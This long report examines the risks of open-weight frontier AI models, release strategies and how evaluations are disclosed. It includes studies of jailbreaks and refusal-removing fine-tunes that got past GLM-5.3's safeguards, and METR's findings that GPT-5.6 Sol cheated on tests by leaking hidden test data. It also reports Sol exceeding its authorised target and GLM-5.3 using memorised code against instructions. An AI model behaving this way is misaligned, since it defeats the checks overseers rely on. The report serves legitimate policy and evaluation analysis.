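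For these lags, CAISI estimated how long ago the best American models had reached GLM-5.3's level, but calculating marginal risk requires knowing how much later someone else would have published an equally capable model. That could be two months or a year, and testing GLM-5.3 can't determine which.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for new flaws. In one session, with less than an hour of human attention over a day, it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. The people supervising the models were professionals who could tell whether the work was progressing, so these sessions show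 that an expert can now do the work faster but are much weaker evidence about what a novice could do in the same 20 minutes.

### How well the safeguards held

Fasano and colleagues report that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated trials. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it engaged in 64 per cent of trials with one simple technique and 92 per cent with another. A version the researchers had altered to weaken its refusals engaged in every trial. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these percentages come from different conditions, so the 100 per cent figure does not mean that every attempt to get round the safeguards succeeds.

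Making the altered version of the model took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The original refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, while the altered version refused about 3 and 2 per cent in two standard sets and 12 per cent in a third. It matched the original on scientific questions and scored only a few percentage points lower on some of the cyber tests.

The $4,400 matters less than it seems, because only one person has to spend it. Several developers posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and anyone could download one for free. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker needed a much larger budget because he was also training the model in new skills. The reported results for GLM-5.3 cover only the model as released or with its refusals weakened, so they don't show how dangerous further training could make it.

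Anthropic says that the same techniques failed against its safeguarded Claude models. But it was testing its own product, which it had the chance to protect against techniques it knew about, and outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate through its instructions than other Chinese open-weight models, but that offers little protection once someone alters the weights.

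### A competitor's evidence

Readers should be careful with Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3, especially those on safeguards, because the model competes with Anthropic's closed models. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found a marked advance in capability, and Z.ai claimed one too. CAISI isn't wholly neutral, since its government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, but Z.ai had no reason to help Anthropic. The figures of 64 and 92 per cent come from Anthropic alone, though they are consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack tasks.

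The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. The company's conduct at launch gives some idea of its position. It acknowledged the danger, tested GLM-5.3 with selected security partners and then published the weights. It also released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, according to a report carried by traeai, which described the model as potentially "a gift" to companies that want a cheaper way to secure their systems.

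Running GLM-5.3 privately takes expensive hardware. Even the Flash version has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. A lone criminal would probably have to rent processors or use a hosting company that might notice him, but the cost hardly affects a government or a well-funded gang. The cost also doesn't protect against a host that is careless or deliberately offers an altered version of the model.

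Defenders can use the same skills, as Fasano and colleagues accept. Their team reported the browser flaws it found to the browser's maintainers. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is good evidence that such models help defenders, but Mythos Preview is a closed model. To show that open weights helped, someone would have to count the flaws that people found and repaired with GLM-5.3 and could not have found with the tools they already had. The tests above measure successful attacks but not repairs, so they can't show whether the release did more good than harm.

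Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. On this view, estimates of the gap are more useful for deciding how quickly to repair systems than for deciding whether to release a model openly. UK AISI also uses its estimate to urge defenders to hurry, but still regards limiting access as one of several ways to reduce the risk.

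### Safeguards meant to survive release

If anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, a developer might do better to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did poorly on questions about such threats but kept their other abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than safeguards added after training had withstood.

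A serious gap in the protection was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's researchers gave their retrained gpt-oss a web browser because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results in biology. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter had removed.

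Wallace and colleagues found less encouraging results from milder filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text in several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace's team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data had not been reduced in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. They took this to mean that the filtering had achieved little, but also that an attacker might not gain much quickly by restoring the missing text. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from trying to remove a subject. But it suggests that a developer who says it "filtered" its data should also report how much it removed and test whether the knowledge is gone.

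Filtering is probably less useful in cybersecurity. Text about dangerous biology is fairly distinct from other text, whereas the skills needed to find a flaw in a program overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair one. A developer that removed all the training data an attacker might learn from would probably end up with a poor programming assistant. It can still decide how much to train the model on attacks. Z.ai chose to have GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, so at least part of the model's skill was not a by-product of learning to program.

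### From test scores to real harm

Test networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The network's designers also made sure that there was a route through it.

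Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that it examined, code memorised from training contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly used memorised code even when explicitly forbidden to. High scores on familiar code may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on a company's private software. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves. Memorisation also can't easily explain the previously unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's sessions.

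A flaw a model reports may be useless to an attacker. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, a benchmark on which Z.ai claimed to have slightly beaten Mythos 5. Models in that study produced 759 crashes. People checked these by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. An attacker also has to do this sorting, unless the model can do it.

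Criminals may also need help with tasks that these tests do not cover. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which has its own brokers, payment systems and markets for tools. He thinks a private model could transform that economy by helping a little with many tasks at once. If he is right, ExploitBench measures a fairly specialised skill, and a model with a mediocre score could still do a lot of damage.

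A more direct experiment would give some people the new model and others the best tools already available, then compare what each group achieved. The subjects would need moderate skill, since people at that level stand to gain most. None of the tests of gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 described here had such a control group. Even that experiment would measure only what people can do in a laboratory, not how many would choose to attack someone or how much damage they would cause.

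To measure real harm, investigators would need to know which attacks involved GLM-5.3, whether the attackers could have carried them out with another model, and how many attacks defenders used GLM-5.3 to prevent. No published figure shows whether the release has led to more successful attacks, or how many more.

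## Release in stages and under conditions

A developer who cannot tell how much harm a release would add can let a few people use the model first and widen access later. The developer then has to choose the first users, decide what to check while they have the model, and say which results would lead to wider access and which would stop the release. Companies tend to describe the first users in some detail but say much less about what would make them stop.

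### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The full model had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and kept the larger ones private, along with the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to invent news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It also called the decision an experiment, because it expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to start discussing what they should publish.

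Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim that the model was dangerous, because OpenAI held the evidence. Some critics thought the company wanted publicity. Others pointed out that it had described its method well enough for a rich propagandist to repeat it.

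OpenAI published versions of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May 2019 and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. It also let research groups at four universities study the larger versions. Irene Solaiman, who later wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, led the report on the results, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-weight version. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write extremist propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

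That last finding is hard to interpret. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the smaller versions may have given people time to prepare, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at the start. The Cornell result has a different weakness, because OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had already published, and most steps look small compared with the previous one. The clearest lesson is that OpenAI's delay could limit access to the model only until somebody else repeated the work. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model in August, after using about $50,000 worth of computing.

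### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs before it released similarly capable models more widely, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less capable model.

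Z.ai always planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, but it delayed them because, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last phase of training. On 14 August it opened the model to customers of its API and coding products, and promised the weights in about two weeks, after more safety evaluation and hardening. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai kept the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, people had already been using the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and Z.ai confirmed the model's identity only around the time it published the weights.

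The Italian firm noze dates the publication of the main model's weights to 25 August in *GLM-5.3*, while KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, gives 28 August in a piece with the same title. KIberblick also concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai's model card gives scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluation, and it does not specify a result that would have kept the weights private. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Wagner has ties to Z.ai, as his organisation has since written a risk framework with the company.

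OpenAI set two levels of access for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified the model as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own scheme. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. In September OpenAI began rolling out a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. It plans to give more defenders a less restricted version through the Daybreak programme.

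| Release | First users | What the developer waited for | Last stage announced | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, for the smallest version; four university groups, for larger ones | Signs of misuse and results from partners | All weights public | No |
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | Safeguards against the most dangerous outputs | No general release planned | Yes |
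| GLM-5.3 | Security partners; API and coding customers | Safety evaluation and hardening | All weights public | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Testers, for full cyber abilities; selected organisations, for the general version | Approval of further defenders | Public version that refuses advanced cyber requests | Yes |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic permanent, because both American companies require organisations to register before using their models most capable of attacks. "Permanent" may be too strong, since either company could drop the requirement at any time, but both can keep it for as long as they think they need it. Z.ai gave up that choice in August. Axios noted that Z.ai acknowledged, when it announced the model, that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the public weights.

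### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues set out how a developer should make such a decision. In their six-stage framework, the developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses the model, evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable, takes measures to reduce it, and puts people in charge of the whole process (governance). An earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has the same six stages, but many of its measures, such as checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, depend on the developer still controlling the model. Tse and colleagues look for substitutes that the developer can apply before release or that other people can apply afterwards.

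The paper covers misuse and accidents involving open-weight models near the frontier. It leaves out the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this danger more than closed release does.

The framework sets thresholds by considering four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model and who oversees them.
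- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from an ordinary user who copies a published trick to a group with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without additional safeguards.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for.

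The risk a release creates depends on the model's capability, the threats and the environment. A model is too dangerous to publish when that risk exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year if defences improve.

Tse and colleagues then argue that developers should set a lower threshold for restricting open-weight models than closed ones. A host can keep some of a closed model's dangerous abilities from the public, but published weights reach everyone at once, and versions with the refusals removed soon circulate. For example, a company that would restrict a closed model scoring 70 on some dangerous task might have to restrict an open-weight model scoring 50. These numbers are invented, because the framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be.

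This seems right in principle, but a developer could easily count the same danger twice. Under the framework, developers are also supposed to test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The score from such a test already reflects the loss of the model's refusals, so lowering the trigger to account for that loss would exaggerate the risk. Lowering it somewhat would still be fair, because nobody can monitor or ban the people who use the weights.

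A developer should retest a model whenever it materially changes the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or how it releases the model. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but later training alone more than doubled its score on one attack benchmark. A company that relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed the increase. Under the framework, a developer should also do more work the closer a model is to the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below it need only simplified evaluation.

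The results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk stays acceptable even after others alter the model. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting by API while the developer considers publishing the weights. A red model has crossed a threshold set in advance for a particular danger, so the developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again. If people discover only after publication that a model is red, the framework offers no remedy beyond a response by everyone else.

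Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing a suitable release channel. They write that vetted partners tested the model first and that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't assign the model a zone. Their only source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, the day it announced the delay. That statement can show what the company intended, but not that it completed the evaluations. Z.ai employees also helped write the framework, so the company is citing its own promise as evidence of good practice.

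The resilience dimension is hard to apply because it refers to the society that receives the model, and a developer cannot publish weights only in countries with good defences. Few frontier models would pass if the least prepared society set the limit, but using the developer's own country as the standard would expose people elsewhere to a risk that nobody assessed. The framework leaves this to the developer's overall judgement and allows for different developers reaching different conclusions about the same model.

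### Who gets chosen

Any list of trusted users leaves people out, and those chosen tend to be large, well-known organizations on good terms with the developer's government. The launch partners in Project Glasswing included several of the world's richest companies. Z.ai made a similar choice, testing its cybersecurity systems on real open-source projects with security teams in China, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

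Developers have a good reason to give big companies access first. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, it protects hundreds of millions of people who never needed access to the model. The Linux Foundation's software runs on the servers of firms that developers would not think to invite. On this view, a developer should choose the people who can repair the most, and it would be odd to exclude the largest software makers for the sake of fairness. But early access also gives these companies a commercial advantage, since they learn what the next models can do before their smaller competitors do.

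Restricted access hurts defenders whom the developer did not think of. Hugging Face is the best-known example, though accounts of what stopped it differ. Its head of machine learning blamed the safeguards on Anthropic's model, and Axios also reports that guardrails on American models were an obstacle. The Stack's *For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, post-training is all you need* reports instead that government-imposed restrictions on cybersecurity AI kept Hugging Face from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could have helped by approving the company faster if the safeguards were at fault, but it may have had no choice if the government was. KIberblick mentions a smaller case, in which a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source maintainer's own program.

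A developer can help some of these people without giving them the model. Z.ai offers to scan open-source code and send the maintainers a list of flaws. This works for a volunteer with a small project, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed to examine a live attack and had little time to wait for another company to do it.

Publishing a model's weights removes the need to decide who gets access. This is the strongest argument against permanent restrictions, and it explains why some defenders accept the risk that attackers will get the model too.

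### What a delay buys

A delay before open release is useful only if the world or the model changes before the delay ends. Defenders may repair the flaws that the model can find, or the developer may learn enough to cancel the release. The developer may also build safeguards into the weights, provided the safeguards still work once outsiders have the weights.

According to Z.ai, its models, with experts checking the results, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the time it announced GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge reports that 53 of these, about 2 per cent, were public that day, while the rest stayed secret as Z.ai notified the projects. Repairs for some of the secret flaws may have been under way, but security researchers commonly give software makers months to repair a flaw, so two weeks was a short time to deal with more than 2,000.

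How much early access helps depends on the defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that people with early access repair 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each week. They will have repaired about 10 per cent after two weeks and about 58 per cent after four months. If none of them looks for flaws, they will have repaired none after either period. Users also have to install the repairs, and an attacker who reads a published repair can often work out what was wrong with the old version.

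Mythos Preview is better evidence that defenders will use the time a staged release gives them, since Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 flaws with it. But those flaws still have to be fixed, and the volunteers who maintain a popular program may not be able to keep up if a model finds new ones every day.

The wait had little visible benefit for the other two reasons behind it. Z.ai did not publish results that might show how seriously it considered keeping the weights private. It said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, but developers posted versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days. Making safeguards that survive release would have required starting much earlier, with the training data, and could not be done in two weeks.

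The delay may also have helped Z.ai commercially. While the weights were private, no other host could offer GLM-5.3, so anyone who wanted it had to go to Z.ai or its partners. The income would have been useful to the company, which a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek described as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". The stated reason may still be true, and a company interested only in money could have kept the weights private for longer.

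### Whom a licence binds

Z.ai added a condition to GLM-5.3's licence, which noze describes as otherwise almost word for word the MIT licence, with permission to use, change, sell and fine-tune the model. The condition applies to businesses that sell "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune the model with real control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

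The clause requires no review if a company builds the model into specific features of its own product or only passes requests on to a model someone else hosts. In practice, the condition applies to the largest cloud companies. The condition alone disqualifies GLM-5.3 as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it makes one use depend on the licensor's permission.

The clause is a rather strange protection against misuse. The largest hosts have security staff, and criminals would probably prefer a host without any. A small company needs no review to offer an altered version of GLM-5.3 to anyone who pays. Nobody needs a review for GLM-5.3-Flash, which comes under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the larger model. The clause may be more useful to Z.ai for bargaining with the cloud companies that could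 undercut its own service, though Z.ai has not said so.

A licence can still influence businesses that obey the law. One careful host may serve many thousands of customers, and a review could make it filter their requests. This influence weakens as people copy and alter the model. Tse and colleagues cite research finding that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over to altered versions uploaded to sharing sites.

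License terms won't stop a criminal who has already decided to break into a hospital, since he needs only the model's files and enough memory to run them. KIberblick found that the model takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed and as little as 217 gigabytes compressed, though with a clear loss of quality. An Apple computer that costs a little over €10,000 could just about load a 467-gigabyte version. KIberblick argues that someone with such a machine could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead, so the release makes less difference to attackers than the headlines suggest. This is fair for an attacker whose requests look harmless, but one whose requests look suspicious would have reason to buy the computer, because no provider can cut off his access to a model he runs himself.

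### Policy in Washington and Beijing

American administrations have so far preferred to encourage open weights. Under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised officials in July 2024 to watch for risks from open-weight models but not yet restrict them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged American developers to publish more of them. Doubts grew in the summer of 2026, when Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American models at hacking. Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

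The US government has announced no general rule requiring developers to obtain permission before publishing weights. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described an agreement that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees but cannot be enforced in court. So far the government has interfered more visibly with closed models, as when export controls took Anthropic's offline that summer. Officials can do that because a closed model has an owner who can switch it off. A ban on Chinese open-weight models could keep American companies from using them but would not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

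China has not settled the question either. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading so much into one line. Xi offered four views on AI, and in the second he asked for greater awareness of risk and for security and control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 government plan, before today's kind of language model existed, and originally referred to sharing technology in general.

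Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. Officials have reasons to like such releases, which put Chinese technology into use around the world and undercut expensive American services. Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own computers.

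Webster doubts that the Communist Party will close the models once dissidents start using them, as foreigners often guess. He points out that the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a change of policy, but saw no sign by mid-August that officials had reached that point.

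For now, the advice from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, is mild. The committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. Debian's guidelines and the Open Source Initiative's definition both rule out prohibiting specific uses.

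## Publishing evaluation results while withholding test material

Developers who keep a model's weights private usually still publish its test results. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests exactly, because the testers keep some of the material secret. Testers have reason to withhold questions, since companies may train their models on published ones, and questions about biological weapons could teach readers something dangerous. Those reasons hardly apply to the rest of the method, such as how many attempts the model had or what counted as a success, and these details can greatly change a score.

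### From a test to a published claim

A developer may publish an evaluation result as a single percentage, and it can withhold material from every step that produced it. Suppose the developer wants to know whether its model can break into a company's network. Someone writes the tasks and a way of marking them. An engineer builds the "harness", the software that passes each task to the model, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, and controls what it can remember between steps. Testers run the model and save transcripts of what it did. They mark the attempts, decide what to do about broken tasks and cheating, and compare the result with a level that the developer has chosen as a reason for concern.

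| Step | What the developer may withhold | What readers then cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | Questions, answers and marking rules | Whether the tasks are fair |
| Building the harness | Prompts, tools and memory settings | Whether two models took the same test |
| Running the model | Number of attempts and computing budget | Whether it succeeds often or occasionally |
| Marking the attempts | Transcripts | Whether it solved a task, remembered the answer or cheated |
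| Choosing what to report | Failures and discarded runs | Whether the published results are typical |
| Drawing a conclusion | The threshold for concern | What result would have changed the decision |

Leaving out the number of attempts can hide a large difference in results. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A developer could honestly publish either figure. The 65 per cent figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10 per cent figure is more relevant if a single failure sets off an alarm.

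Transcripts are harder to publish than a count of attempts because they contain the test questions and sometimes a working attack, and competitors could use them for distillation. A developer can still let an outside evaluator read them in confidence.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games that a model has to learn without instructions. The model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps others in a set it calls Semi-Private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Semi-Private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

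ARC Prize's Standard harness requires a model to write notes to itself and choose which to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness, so memory mattered more here than reasoning effort.

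OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company argued that testers should use the settings customers get in its products.

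ARC Prize prefers to compare companies' models with a plain harness, so that every model is tested under the same conditions. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with one. Someone deciding whether to buy Astra probably learns more from results under OpenAI's settings, but comparing it with a competitor's model requires a common test. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the score is genuine, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels the conditions.

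Readers had trouble because the scores were reported without their test conditions. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure in the opening text of its launch page without naming the harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW found that news reports had widely compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledged that it had done the same. On the Standard harness alone, the gain was 55 points instead of 92. Even Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' reports into trading cards to help people find gaps in the reports, prints the single figure 99.9 on Astra's card.

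ARC Prize cleared this up without revealing the Semi-Private games. It published the scores and costs for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and documented both approaches in its open-source testing code.

### How METR counted cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

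| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

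In an invented example, a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length. It solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the testers count cheating as failure, 57 per cent if they discard those attempts (8 out of 14), and 70 per cent if they count cheating as success. The rate exceeds 50 per cent under the last two rules, so whether tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon depends on a decision that testers make after the run.

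Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting estimate has such a wide interval. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It also suspected that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so withholding them would leave out part of the explanation.

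METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can see how METR handled the cheating, but they cannot check some of the evidence for its conclusion. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

### What three developers disclosed

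Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic announced GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 within six weeks of one another in August and September 2026. (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic.) Z.ai's model card is mainly a technical description for people who download the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 opens with a summary of its safety tests. OpenAI has a long system card for Astra too, but its launch page, which is promotional, probably reaches more people.

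| | Anthropic's system card, summary | OpenAI's launch page | Z.ai's model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5, closed | GPT-6 Astra, closed | GLM-5.3, open-weight |
| A condition disclosed | Some agent tests ran without production safeguards | The older model in a safety test ran without production safeguards | Attack scores gave partial credit and combined three rounds |
| Unfavourable safety results | Several, including fewer refusals of malicious requests | An older model's failures | No safety results |
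| Threshold for concern | Described in words for weapons; a doubling of pace for AI research | "Critical" for cybersecurity, set out in a separate framework | None stated |

Anthropic volunteered the most unfavorable results. In its tests of models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It had also become worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Customers could use these findings to decide where the model needs supervision, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose which findings to include in the summary.

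OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0 per cent. In the sentence announcing these results, OpenAI does not state the number of trials or make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. The number of trials matters because zero failures in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Zero in 300 would lower that limit to 1 per cent.

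Z.ai's card leaves out the most about safety, but outsiders can fill some of the gaps because they have the weights. CAISI and Anthropic did so within weeks, though too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish. An open-weight developer can do better. OpenAI's 2025 card for gpt-oss reported worst-case tests against a named threshold.

Even in a long report, the threshold is often the vaguest part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and admitted "some uncertainty" about this judgement.

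Its card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on biological problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked how high the numbers would have had to be for it to reach that level. A fixed score might be a mistake, because experts have to weigh several kinds of evidence and a model could pass one test for an uninteresting reason. But if a company doesn't name any result in advance, it can keep concluding that each model is only slightly better than the last.

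For research automation, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card sets a numerical threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development that the company can attribute to AI. This gave outsiders something definite to argue about when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold. In objecting to that decision, thezvi cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not settle the matter. A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for research automation and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

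### The case for secret questions

A held-out test is one whose questions the testers keep secret so that developers cannot train models on them. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, instead has 500 public problems taken from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then has to write a repair that passes automatic checks. Because the projects are public, their code, including the correct repairs, ended up in training data.

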